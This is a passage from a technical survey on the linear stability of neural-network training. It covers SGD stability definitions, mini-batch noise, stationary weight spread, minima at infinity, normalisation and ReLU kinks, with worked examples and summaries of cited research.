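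Lowering the step size late in training does not guarantee that the linear system becomes accurate either. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then switched to η = 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only near 300, the new stability limit. The reduction helps only if training ends before the sharpness reaches the new limit.

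Recording ηλ, the product of step size and sharpness, during training is therefore useful. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step multiplies the size of the sharpest component by ηλ − 1, and the nonlinear terms change that factor by an amount proportional to the squared displacement. The linear system describes the component well only if this change is small compared with the margin 2 − ηλ.

In the two-weight network on the line a = b, where each weight is at 1 + x, the nonlinear terms change the factor by about 8x² on average over two steps. With η = 0.95 the margin is 0.1, and the linear system is accurate only when x is well below 0.11. With η = 0.999 the margin is 0.002, and x has to be well below 0.016. The size of the region where the linear system is accurate is proportional to the square root of the margin, even though the minimum and its Hessian are the same for both step sizes.

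## Mini-batch noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Its linearised dynamics near a minimum form a random linear system, which can be stable by one definition and unstable by another. Some sequences of batches can also move the weights out of the region where the linear system is accurate.

### The random linear system

At each step, SGD draws a batch of B examples from the N in the training set and moves the weights along minus the gradient of their average loss. Write gᵢ and Hᵢ for the gradient and Hessian of example i's loss at the minimum w*, and g_B and H_B for their averages over the batch. To first order in δ, one step is

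δ → (I − ηH_B)δ − ηg_B

Averaged over all possible batches, H_B equals H and g_B equals zero, because w* is a minimum of the full loss.

At an interpolating minimum every example has zero gradient, so the last term, −ηg_B, is zero. Each step then multiplies δ by the random matrix I − ηH_B. The noise shrinks as the weights approach the minimum, so SGD can converge with a fixed step size. At any other minimum, −ηg_B keeps perturbing the weights.

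The two-weight network shows multiplicative noise when it is trained on two examples whose squared inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, each with a correct answer equal to its input. The full loss is still ½(ab − 1)², but at (1, 1) the curvature across the valley is 1 for one example and 3 for the other. With one example per batch, each step multiplies the displacement across the valley by 1 − η or 1 − 3η, with equal probability. The displacement along the valley floor never changes, because both examples' losses are flat in that direction.

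### Three definitions of stability

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) show in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* that the average displacement over many runs follows full-batch gradient descent exactly. It therefore stays bounded for learning rates up to the usual threshold of 2/sharpness, which is η = 1 in the example. Bounded average displacement is a weak requirement for stability, because large displacements on opposite sides of the minimum cancel. Stronger definitions use the distance ‖δ‖, which cannot cancel because it is never negative.

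If the loss curves in only one direction, a step on example i multiplies the distance to the minimum by mᵢ = |1 − ηhᵢ|, where η is the learning rate and hᵢ is that example's curvature.

| Definition | Requirement | Condition on mᵢ | Limit on η for curvatures 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable in mean square | The average of ‖δ‖² stays bounded | Average of mᵢ² at most 1 | 0.8 |
| Stable in expectation | The average of ‖δ‖ stays bounded | Average of mᵢ at most 1 | 1 |
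| Stable along typical runs | ‖δ‖ goes to zero in almost every run | Average of ln mᵢ below 0 | 1.33 |

The logarithm appears because ln‖δ‖ changes by a random amount ln mᵢ at each step. By the law of large numbers, the total change over a long run is close to the number of steps times the average of ln mᵢ.

Meterez and colleagues use the same pair of curvatures at η = 1, where each step multiplies the displacement by 0 or −2. After t steps, a run has reached the minimum with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ; otherwise, its distance from the minimum has grown by a factor of 2ᵗ. Almost every run therefore converges, yet the mean square distance grows as 2ᵗ. After 30 steps, the mean comes entirely from about one run in a billion, which is about a billion times further from the minimum than when it started.

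*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) illustrates the same gap with the process exp(Bₜ − t/4), where Bₜ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Bₜ typically has size √t, so the process goes to zero in almost every run, but its mean is exp(t/4).

Researchers also use other definitions of stability. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) distinguishes stability in probability, where runs that start near an equilibrium stay near it with high probability, from the condition that a quantity such as the loss falls on average at each step.

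### The mean-square threshold

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, proposed the mean-square criterion for SGD. They found that the sharpness of a minimum does not determine its stability alone. What they call non-uniformity, the variation in curvature between examples, matters too. For one weight, with average curvature h and variance s² between examples, the condition is

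η ≤ 2h/(h² + ps²), with p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1))

The factor p is 1 for single-example batches and 0 for the full batch. For batch sizes in between, it is close to 1/B when N is large. In the example, h = 2, s² = 1 and p = 1, which gives a limit of 0.8. In a large training set with the same average and variance, batches of 32 would raise the limit to 0.992, almost the full-batch value of 1.

For many weights, let Σ (written without an index) be the average of the matrix δδᵀ over runs. At an interpolating minimum, one step of the linear system changes it to

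Σ → E[(I − ηH_B)Σ(I − ηH_B)]

where E denotes the average over batches. This rule is deterministic and linear in Σ, although each run is random. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used rules of this kind to characterise the stability of any moment of the distance. Their exact mean-square condition requires a search over all possible matrices Σ for one that grows, which is hard to carry out.

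Mulayoff and Michaeli removed the search. They expand the rule as

Σ → Σ − 2ηF(Σ) + η²G(Σ)

F(Σ) = ½(HΣ + ΣH)
G(Σ) = (1 − p)HΣH + p × (the average of HᵢΣHᵢ over all examples)

F and G are linear maps on matrices, so they have eigenvalues like any other linear map. Not every matrix can be an average of δδᵀ, since such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. But Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the fastest-growing matrix always satisfies this restriction, so one can ignore it and solve an ordinary eigenvalue problem. The linear system is stable in mean square exactly when

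η ≤ 2/λ_max(F⁺G)

Here F⁺ inverts F away from the flat directions, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With the full batch, this reduces to 2/sharpness.

The form of G also implies that SGD with batches of B examples has the same threshold as a method that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise, and that larger batches never lower this threshold.

For a network with a million weights, F and G act on matrices with a trillion entries, so nobody can compute the threshold directly. Mulayoff and Michaeli therefore give simpler necessary conditions. One is the one-weight formula applied along the sharpest eigenvector, with h equal to the sharpness and s² the variance of the examples' curvatures in that direction.

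Experiments to test the theory used networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with squared error on a subset of MNIST. Each run started from large weights, near an unstable minimum, and raised the step size η gradually so that SGD would stop close to the edge of the stable region. The final sharpness almost equalled 2/η with batches of 32 or more, but was far lower with very small batches. For batches of one or two examples, a computable lower bound on λ_max(F⁺G) matched 2/η over a wide range of step sizes, as it should if the threshold is correct. Because the experiments forced SGD towards the edge, they do not show that ordinary training ends there.

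### Typical runs of the real network

*Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) extends the logarithmic condition to many weights. If P_n is the product of the matrices I − ηH_B from n successive steps, restricted to the curved directions, then (1/n) log ‖P_n‖ approaches the same number χ in almost every run as n grows. This number is the Lyapunov exponent, and a typical distance behaves like exp(χn). For full-batch gradient descent, χ is the logarithm of the largest value of |1 − ηλ|.

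Chemnitz and Engel prove that the sign of χ also determines whether SGD can converge near w* under the full nonlinear dynamics. If χ is negative at w*, SGD from a random start has a positive probability of converging to a minimum in any neighbourhood of w*, however small. If χ is positive, w* has a neighbourhood in which SGD has zero probability of converging to any minimum. They leave the case χ = 0 open.

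The stable case is harder to prove than for gradient descent because, even when χ is negative, a run's distance from the minimum can grow by a random factor before it shrinks. The run has to start close enough to the minimum that this early growth does not carry it out of the region where the linear system is accurate.

The theorem assumes a smooth network with one output and batches of a single example. The gradients of the output on different examples must be linearly independent at every interpolating minimum, so that the minima form a smooth surface. Two further conditions exclude coincidences, such as an example whose squared gradient length is exactly 1/η or 2/η. Chemnitz and Engel expect larger batches to need only small changes to the proof. But the result does not extend to classification with cross-entropy, which has no minimum at finite weights. The theorem also does not cover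 the two-example network above, because its two gradients are parallel.

For curvatures 1 and 3, typical runs of the linear system converge up to η = 1.33, beyond the limit of 1 for full-batch gradient descent. An earlier theory of stability in probability predicted that SGD could converge far beyond the full-batch threshold, but Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that extensive experiments, including those of Cohen and colleagues, did not show this. As far as Chemnitz and Engel report, nobody has tracked χ through the training of a large network, and they describe computing it as a challenge. χ depends only on the tangent kernel, so computing it is less difficult than the number of weights suggests.

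### When one batch decides the average

Mulayoff and Stich construct a case where the linear system predicts the wrong answer for the average distance. SGD has two batches with one weight x, and picks either with probability ½:

f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴
fₐ(x) = ½ax², with a = 0.5

Both have their minimum at 0, so it is an interpolating minimum. Alone, f₊ has a stability threshold of 2 and fₐ a threshold of 4. The linear mean-square threshold for the pair is

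2(1 + a)/(1 + a²) = 2.4

At η = 2.2, a step of the linear system multiplies the distance by 1.2 on f₊ and by 0.1 on fₐ. On average, a step multiplies the squared distance by 0.725. The Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln(1.2 × 0.1), or about −1.06, so a typical distance falls to about a third of its previous value at each step. The linear system is stable by all three definitions.

Mulayoff and Stich prove that the true iterates nevertheless diverge in expectation for every η above 2 and every start except 0. An exact step on f₊ moves an iterate at distance d from the minimum to distance 1.2d + 2.2d³. Starting from x = 0.1, the distance is 16 after nine draws of f₊ in a row, about 9,000 after ten and 1.6 trillion after eleven. Eleven draws in a row have probability 1/2,048, so this sequence adds about 800 million to the average distance. Each further draw of f₊ halves the probability but roughly cubes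 the distance, so the average goes to infinity.

A run that gets this far out seldom returns, because a draw of fₐ only divides the distance by ten. From x = 0.1, about one run in 800 escapes to infinity and the others converge to 0. From x = 0.01, fewer than one run in four million escapes. The linear system therefore correctly describes typical runs that start close to the minimum, and the infinite average comes from the rare escapes.

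More generally, if gradient descent on some single batch diverges faster than any exponential, SGD diverges in expectation, because the probability of drawing that batch t times in a row falls only exponentially with t. For a real training set, that probability can be too small to matter. With 50,000 examples and batches of one, the chance of drawing a given example ten times in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁷. The average can therefore be infinite even if SGD does not diverge in practice, although a run of different unstable batches could have the same effect as one repeated batch.

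The nonlinear terms can also end an escape instead of speeding it up. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* identifies three ways a spike can end: the curvature falls gradually, ReLU neurons switch off, or nonlinear effects stop the spike in a single step.

Mulayoff and Stich also give a sufficient condition for stability. If η is below 2/sharpness for every possible batch, with sharpness measured at w*, then nonlinear iterates that start close enough to w* converge to it in expectation, and the expected value of every even power of their distance from w* goes to zero. In the example this requires η < 2, and the divergence begins at η = 2.

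The proof uses all the moments of the displacement together. Under the nonlinear rule, each moment depends linearly on the higher ones, so the moments form an infinite linear system. Close enough to the minimum, the condition on the batches ensures that this system contracts.

The theorem assumes that every example's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. With squared error and one output, an example's Hessian at an interpolating minimum has rank one, so any network with more than one weight violates this assumption. The proof needs each batch's Hessian to be invertible, which also fails when a batch has fewer examples than the network has weights. The theorem supports the idea that a step size safe for every batch is safe overall, but it doesn't cover overparametrised networks.

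### The stability boundary of a language model

Meterez and colleagues measured the boundary directly in their language model with 150 million weights. At several checkpoints, they replaced the loss on each batch with a quadratic built from the Gauss–Newton matrix and froze Adam's divisors, which makes training a random linear system. They then trained this system with step sizes and batch sizes from a quarter to four times the original values, using ten random orderings of the data. They counted a run as divergent once its loss reached 100.

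The one-weight formula predicts the shape of the boundary. With p ≈ 1/B, it reads

η(h² + s²/B) ≤ 2h

When batches are small, s²/B is larger than h², and η/B has to stay below 2h/s². When batches are large, h² is the larger term, and η has to stay below 2/h whatever the batch size. The measurements matched this pattern. For models trained with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, halving the batch size was about as destabilising as doubling the step size. For the model trained with batches of 1,024, only the step size mattered. Halving the original step size always gave a stable system, so every model had trained with a step size at most twice its stability limit. Meterez and colleagues call the small-batch case a stochastic edge of stability.

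In some settings, a system was stable at (η, B) but unstable at (η/2, B/2). The mean-square theory rules this out, since η/B is the same and the step is smaller. Typical-run stability allows such reversals, so Meterez and colleagues suggest that SGD is sometimes stable along typical runs but not in mean square.

The other concerns outliers. With Adam's divisors frozen, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike until the researchers removed the 1 percent of sequences with the most extreme curvature. They connect these spikes to rare tokens and to neurons that seldom activate. Adam's divisors for the corresponding weights shrink almost to zero, so the next gradient produces a very large step. A few training examples can therefore determine whether a linear system is stable in practice as well as in constructed cases, although the real network kept training here.

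### How far the weights spread around a minimum

At a minimum that does not fit every example, the additive noise prevents convergence, and the linear system predicts how far the weights spread instead. Let C be the covariance matrix of g_B, the gradient noise at w*. Once the average displacement has settled at zero, the noise and the displacement before the step are uncorrelated, so

Σ → E[(I − ηH_B)Σ(I − ηH_B)] + η²C

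In a stationary state Σ no longer changes. Multiplying out and cancelling Σ from both sides leaves

HΣ + ΣH = η(C + E[H_BΣH_B])

For small η, Σ is itself proportional to η, so the last term is negligible and

HΣ + ΣH = ηC

In the eigenbasis of H, this gives Σᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), so the variance along eigenvector i is ηCᵢᵢ/(2λᵢ). The noise therefore raises the average loss by η/4 times the trace of C. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the covariance without assuming a small learning rate, and use it to explain why lowering the learning rate reduces the training loss.

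In the two-weight network, suppose two examples with input 1 have targets 0.9 and 1.1. The full loss is ½(ab − 1)² + 0.005. At (1, 1), the single-example gradients point across the valley with variance 0.02, and the curvature in that direction is 2. For a learning rate of η = 0.1, the predicted variance of the weights across the valley is 0.0005, so the output ab fluctuates by about 0.03 around 1. This raises the full loss by 0.0005 on average, a tenth of its minimum value.

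The small-step formula becomes inaccurate near the stability threshold. With additive noise of variance c alone, the exact variance along a direction of curvature λ is

ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ))

The stationary variance is twice its small-step value at ηλ = 1 and goes to infinity as ηλ approaches 2. If the noise acts along a flat direction, no stationary state exists and the weights wander along that direction indefinitely.

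The formula's prediction for trained networks depends on C. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights should spread most along flat directions, like a particle in thermal equilibrium. If C is proportional to H, the weights should have the same variance in every direction. Proportionality is the natural guess for squared error when each example's error is unrelated to its gradient ∇f(xᵢ), since example i contributes the product of the two to the noise.

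Neither guess matches the measurements. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) split the fluctuations of the weights during SGD into principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the weights vary along them. The variance was larger in sharper directions, and this inverse relation between variance and flatness held for several batch sizes and learning rates. A direction's flatness here is the distance along it between the two points on either side of the minimum where the loss reaches e times its minimum value (*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2022).

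This rules out thermal equilibrium with uniform noise, but not the equation HΣ + ΣH = ηC, which can produce the same result if C grows quickly enough with curvature. The measurement window may also contribute to the result. A direction needs about 1/(ηλ) steps to reach its stationary variance. Over a much shorter window of T steps, the weights still follow a random walk, whose variance around its own average is about η²CᵢᵢT/6. This variance is not divided by λ, so sharp directions, where the noise is usually stronger, would show larger variance even if the linear system were exact. A decisive test would measure H, C and Σ at the same weights, over a window long enough for the flattest directions included.

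*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives the inverse relation in linear networks. It also notes that, because the noise covariance differs from the Hessian, the stationary state lacks detailed balance, the property that each movement between two regions is as frequent as its reverse. The weights can therefore keep circulating around the minimum while their overall spread stays constant.

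### Gradients that arrive at random times

In Vastola's model of occasional learning signals, the randomness comes from when updates arrive. Each weight receives its gradient only at random moments, at an average rate ρ, and each update is proportional to 1/ρ, so the average update is the same at every rate. For one weight with curvature λ, each arrival multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − λ/ρ. The displacement averaged over runs always decays, even if each arrival overshoots by more than the last, because arrival times differ between runs and positive and negative displacements cancel.

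The variance V has a threshold. With weight decay of strength γ and noise of variance σ² on the arriving gradient, it follows

dV/dt = −(2λ + 2γ − λ²/ρ)V + (σ² + g²)/ρ

once the average has settled. Here g is the gradient of the loss, without the weight-decay penalty, at the settled average. Weight decay pulls that average away from the minimum of the loss, so g is generally zero only when γ is. The factor in front of V has to be negative, which gives the critical rate

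ρ_c = λ²/(2(λ + γ))

Above the critical rate ρ_c, V settles at (σ² + g²)/(2(λ + γ)(ρ − ρ_c)). The noise σ² changes the size of the fluctuations but not ρ_c, whereas weight decay lowers ρ_c.

Vastola also treats chains of single weights. Without weight decay, and for inputs of unit variance and a target of 1, the critical rate is ½ at every depth. In the two-weight network, for example, each weight alone has curvature 1 at (1, 1), so an arrival at either weight multiplies the output error by about 1 − 1/ρ, which shrinks the error when ρ is above ½. If both weights always received their gradients together, the relevant curvature would be 2 and the critical rate would double to 1.

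In the two-layer network of the earlier test, Vastola trained only the hidden layer's biases and the output layer's parameters. Over short times, the growth rate of the output variance near the known solution matched the linear prediction, and it could become positive below the critical rate. The one-weight formula suggests why training still looked unstable somewhat above the critical rate. At 1.2 times the critical rate, the stationary variance is five times as large as at twice the critical rate, and the fluctuations take three times as long to settle.

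## When training has no smooth minimum to linearise around

Every linear system so far describes motion around a minimum at finite weights where the loss has second derivatives. Many networks train without such a minimum. The loss may keep falling as the weights go to infinity, it may not depend on the length of the weight vector, or it may have a kink at its minimum. Training can also stop at weights where the gradient is still far from zero.

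### Minima at infinity

Cross-entropy keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident in correct answers, but it never reaches zero. The simplest loss of this kind has one weight, L(w) = exp(−w). From w = 0, gradient flow gives

w = log(1 + t)

The loss and the curvature both equal exp(−w) = 1/(1 + t). After 1,000 time units, the weight is 6.9 and the curvature is 0.001. The weight has no equilibrium to approach, and the curvature approaches zero as the weight grows.

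Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a linear classifier has no equilibrium if some weight vector v classifies every training example correctly. Whatever the current weights are, moving along v lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. The loss falls as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the direction of the weights approaches its limit only as 1/log t.

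For deep networks without bias terms, Lyu and Li proved similar growth rates but could not guarantee that the direction converges. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove that it does under the exponential loss. Their theorem also covers networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It requires that, for large weights, the output grow roughly like the M-th power of the weights' length, where M is a whole number. The loss must also have fallen below a threshold that depends on how far the network departs from an exact M-th power. The network must consist of standard operations, which excludes functions that oscillate endlessly, like Lyu and Li's counterexample.

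The norm of the weights then grows as (log t)^(1/M). With M = 10, training for a million time units instead of a thousand increases the norm by only about 7 percent. In a plot of the norm, such a run would look as if it had converged.

A change of variables can bring the minimum in from infinity, but it doesn't restore the linear system. With u = exp(−w), the one-weight example becomes

du/dt = −u²

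This equation has an equilibrium at u = 0 but no linear term there, so the linearised system predicts no motion. Banburski and colleagues likewise conclude that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero at a minimum at infinity.

One can still linearise around the path that training follows. In the one-weight example, the distance between two runs that start close together shrinks as 1/t, because the curvature along their path is 1/(1 + t). In general, a displacement along a direction with curvature c/t shrinks as t^(−c) rather than exponentially. Increasing the step size as the loss falls can compensate for the vanishing curvature. If the step size is η divided by the current loss, each step adds exactly η to w, and the loss falls exponentially. With a schedule of this kind, Lyu and Li reduced the loss of a convolutional network on MNIST to below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ within 9,000 epochs.

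Because the curvature shrinks, a step size that is unstable early in training can become stable later. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) note in their tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that the sharpness in logistic regression never exceeds the loss if the inputs have length at most 1. A fixed step size η that makes training oscillate at first is therefore below the stability threshold once the loss is under 2/η. When some weight vector classifies every example correctly, the oscillating phase lasts a number of steps proportional to η for large η, and afterwards the loss falls at every step.

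### How a finite minimum can return

Weight decay creates a finite minimum. With a penalty (γ/2)w², the one-weight example has its minimum where exp(−w) = γw. For γ = 0.001 this is at w = 5.25, with curvature

exp(−5.25) + 0.001 ≈ 0.006

The linear system exists again, but it converges slowly. With η = 0.1, a displacement takes about 1,600 steps to shrink by a factor of e. For γ = 10⁻⁶, the minimum moves only to w = 11.4, but the same shrinkage takes about 800,000 steps.

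Larger steps help more than the linear system suggests. For penalised logistic regression, Wu and colleagues report that gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/γ at ordinary step sizes, but only about 1/√γ steps when the step size is of order 1/√γ. The weights overshoot far past the minimum, then move back. In the one-weight example with γ = 0.001, gradient descent from w = 0 takes about 760 steps to get within 0.01 of the minimum at η = 1. At η = 30 the first step lands at w = 30, and the whole run takes about 80 steps. The linear stability threshold at the minimum is η = 320, but Wu and colleagues describe the global behaviour as unknown for step sizes between order 1/√γ and that threshold.

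Misclassified examples can also create a finite minimum. Banburski and colleagues consider one weight and two examples with the loss

L(w) = exp(x₁w) + exp(−x₂w)

Here x₁ and x₂ are positive sizes, and with w > 0 the classifier gets the first example wrong and the second one right. Raising w lowers the loss on one and raises it on the other. The two effects balance at

w* = log(x₂/x₁)/(x₁ + x₂)

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 this gives w* = 0.23 with curvature 3.8, about 600 times the curvature that the penalty produced. The equilibrium is hyperbolic, so the linearisation theorems apply.

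But errors on a few examples stop only some of the weights from growing indefinitely. Suppose the classifier is right on a third example that depends only on a second weight, w₂. The loss then includes exp(−w₂), and w₂ keeps growing like log t while w₁ converges to 0.23. A large network that misclassifies some examples may therefore have a finite minimum in some directions and none in others.

### Losses that ignore the length of the weights

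Normalisation layers cause a different problem. Rescaling the weights w that feed a batch-normalised unit does not change the loss, so L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Differentiating this equation gives three facts:

w · ∇L(w) = 0
∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c
H(cw) = H(w)/c²

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and doubling the weights divides the curvature in every direction by four without changing the function the network computes.

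By Pythagoras, each step of gradient descent then lengthens the weights:

‖w‖² → ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

Gradient steps lengthen the weights of a normalised layer, and weight decay with coefficient γ shortens them. With both effects present, these weights have no equilibrium. An equilibrium would need ∇L(w) = −γw, but the gradient is perpendicular to w, so both sides would have to be zero, and the normalised network is undefined at w = 0.

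A small example shows how this disrupts the linear analysis. Take two weights and the loss

L(a,b) = b²/(a² + b²)

The loss depends only on the direction of (a, b), and every point with b = 0 and a ≠ 0 is a minimum. The curvature across this line is λ = 2/a². If training starts near a = 1 with learning rate η = 0.1, then ηλ = 0.2 and the minimum is stable. With weight decay γ = 0.001, a shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step. After about 11,500 steps, a has fallen to 0.32 and ηλ has reached 2. Beyond this point, any disturbance in b grows. The resulting large gradient lengthens the weight vector, which brings ηλ back below 2, and training settles until weight decay makes it unstable again.

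*Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites several reports of large oscillations in training on CIFAR-10, including work by Lobacheva and colleagues on periodic behaviour in networks like these, trained with batch normalisation and weight decay. The cycle in the two-weight example is one possible mechanism. It implies that the interval between instabilities should grow as 1/(ηγ), which an experiment could check by varying η and γ.

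The direction u = w/‖w‖ is a better object for a linear system. To first order, and before rescaling u to length 1, it follows

u → u − (η/‖w‖²)∇L(u)

When a unit with weights w is normalised, the direction of w follows gradient descent on a sphere with effective step size η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. The direction can have an equilibrium even when the weights do not, and that equilibrium is linearly stable if η/‖w‖² is less than 2 divided by the sharpness at length 1. In a network with many normalised units, each has its own length and so its own effective step size. These lengths can be treated as constant, as theorists treat Adam's divisors, as long as they change slowly. Weight decay with coefficient γ, acting alone, changes a length appreciably over about 1/(ηγ) steps, which is 100,000 for η = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁴.

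Mini-batch noise lengthens the weights and weight decay shortens them until the two effects balance. Each step then turns the weight direction by about √(2ηγ) radians, or a quarter of a degree for the same η and γ. The direction keeps changing, so even this linear system describes fluctuations around an equilibrium, as in the section on mini-batch noise.

### Kinks

The kink in the ReLU function puts kinks in the loss. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, study how these kinks affect the minima of classifiers with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), where f is the output and y is the label, 1 or −1. The hinge loss has its own kink. Together the kinks divide weight space into open cells, and within a cell each unit stays either on or off for each training example.

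Inside a cell, the loss is linear in each weight when the others stay fixed. Every diagonal entry of the Hessian is therefore zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Either they are all zero or some are positive and some negative. Laurent and von Brecht use a stronger property of such functions, the maximum principle, to prove that a minimum can lie only in a cell where the loss is constant or on a boundary between cells. The Hessian is zero in such a cell and may not exist on a boundary.

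The two-weight network shows the first case when it has a ReLU after the first weight and is trained with the hinge loss on input 1 with label 1. For a > 0 the loss is max(0, 1 − ab). Below the hyperbola ab = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues −1 and 1, and above it the loss is zero. Gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) follows a = b = 0.5exp(t), reaches (1, 1) at time 0.69 and stops. No linear system with a fixed Hessian can reproduce this stop, because its displacements from an equilibrium never reach zero in finite time.

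A minimum on a kink behaves differently. Take a single weight and the loss

L(w) = ½max(0, 1 − w) + ½max(0, 1 + 2w)

The loss has a V-shaped minimum at w = −0.5, with slope −½ on the left and ½ on the right. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves w by 0.05 at every step, however close w is to the minimum, and ends up jumping back and forth across the kink. Lowering η shrinks the jumps, but no step size makes the update rule linear near the kink.

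Laurent and von Brecht prove that minima that touch no flat cell have positive loss. In a fully connected network with leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, minima in flat cells have zero loss for almost all datasets. With ordinary ReLUs, a flat cell can also contain bad minima, where every hidden unit outputs zero for some example, so the network's output doesn't depend on that example's input.

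These results depend heavily on the hinge loss. Squared error and cross-entropy curve within each cell, so a ReLU network can have smooth minima under them. Adding a ReLU to the two-weight network with squared error leaves the Hessian at (1, 1) unchanged, because the nearest kink is at a = 0. The linear system applies there as long as no unit switches on or off for any example during training. In large networks the cells may be tiny, because a network with 10,000 hidden units and 50,000 training examples has up to 500 million surfaces where some unit switches for some example.

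Crossing one of these surfaces usually changes the gradient only a little, but many crossings can add up to a curvature that the Hessian misses. For example, let

L(w) = (1/1000) Σᵢ max(0, w − cᵢ)

with the 1,000 kinks cᵢ spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Yet over distances much longer than 0.001 the loss is almost ½w², with curvature 1. A Hessian from backpropagation would give 0. The difference formula used for large language models would give about 1 at ε = 0.05, but at ε = 0.0001 it would give either 0 or about 5, depending on whether a kink falls between the two points. At an interpolating minimum with squared error, the kinks contribute nothing to the Hessian because the residuals multiply their effect. In networks that do not fit their data, the measured Hessian can depend on the scale of the measurement.

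Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation removes the kinks, but the linear system can still be accurate only over a short distance. *Theory IIIb* suggests x/(1 + exp(−x/s)), with a small constant s. Its second derivative at 0 is 1/(2s). A smaller s brings the function closer to ReLU but shortens the distance over which the Hessian changes, and therefore the distance over which the linear system is accurate.

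Another approach assigns a set of gradients to each kink. Lyu and Li define gradient flow this way, with the set containing every weighted average of the gradients at nearby smooth points. At the minimum of the V-shaped loss, the set runs from −½ to ½. It contains zero, so the flow can stop there. This makes the flow well defined for ReLU networks but does not provide a Hessian.

### Training that stops away from an equilibrium

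Even when a suitable minimum exists, training may never reach it. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet with the standard schedule, which starts at a step size of 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 passes through the data. The training loss levelled off at each step size, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly constant instead of falling to zero. Small samples exaggerate this norm, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from larger and larger samples. The estimate fell from 2.68 with a few hundred images to 0.70 with 160,000, by which point it had almost stopped falling.

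Longer training did not help. A run of 300 passes through the data at a constant step size of 0.01 made no clear progress after about 50. The gradient also stayed nonzero for a Transformer-XL language model trained on Wikipedia text for 200,000 steps, but it went to zero for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which the network fits almost perfectly. Whether the gradient reaches zero therefore seems to depend on whether the network can fit its data.

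A nonzero gradient does not by itself rule out a minimum, since mini-batch noise keeps the weights spread around one. In the linear system for small steps, the average squared norm of the full gradient is

(η/2) Σᵢ λᵢCᵢᵢ

where Cᵢᵢ is the variance of the gradient noise along eigenvector i. If H and C stayed fixed, dividing η by ten would therefore make the gradient about three times smaller once the weights had settled. Zhang and colleagues found no such drop between stages. In separate runs with constant step sizes, smaller steps even went with larger gradients, more noise and greater sharpness. This is good evidence against a single quadratic basin that stays the same throughout training. It does not exclude a different basin for each step size, because sharpness that grows as η shrinks can keep the gradient large.

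ResNet-101 also uses batch normalisation, which complicates the comparison. When noise and weight decay balance, the weight norm of each normalised unit is proportional to η^¼. Reducing η tenfold then makes the weight norm about 1.8 times smaller and the gradient norm about 1.8 times larger, even if the network computes the same function. Multiplying each unit's gradient norm by its weight norm would remove this effect.

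The weights also keep moving after the loss has settled. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) trained five standard pretrained ImageNet classifiers for ten more epochs. The length of each step stayed almost constant, while the squared distance from where training resumed grew as a power of the number of steps. This happened even in networks without normalisation layers, so scale invariance cannot be the only cause.

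Kunin and colleagues explain the motion with a quadratic loss, momentum and noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian. For a batch size B and momentum β, they predict an average squared step of

η²σ² tr(H)/(B(1 − β²))

Here σ² is the constant of proportionality and tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. They measured σ² tr(H) as one number in a single ResNet-18 run and used it to predict the step lengths for other values of η, B and β almost exactly. This match shows that the noise level stayed constant but gives little information about curvature. Momentum and independent noise alone produce the factor 1/(B(1 − β²)), so the formula would also hold on a flat loss with the same total noise. They nevertheless take the match as strong evidence that the network stayed in the same quadratic basin.

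Kunin and colleagues also tested the curvature more directly by projecting the ResNet-18 run onto the first and thirtieth eigenvectors of the Hessian, whose curvatures differ by a factor of about 6. The weights spread about equally along both, as the theory predicts, and oscillated at different rates. These results are evidence for a quadratic basin along a few sharp directions. However, the equal spread does not match the earlier finding that weights vary more along sharper directions, so it may not hold in general.

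The weights' growing distance from their starting point is also compatible with a minimum. With the default step size of 10⁻⁴ and momentum of 0.9, such a run of about 50,000 steps is too short for the weights to settle along directions with curvature below about 0.02. They would still be moving away from their starting point along these directions even if the loss were exactly quadratic.

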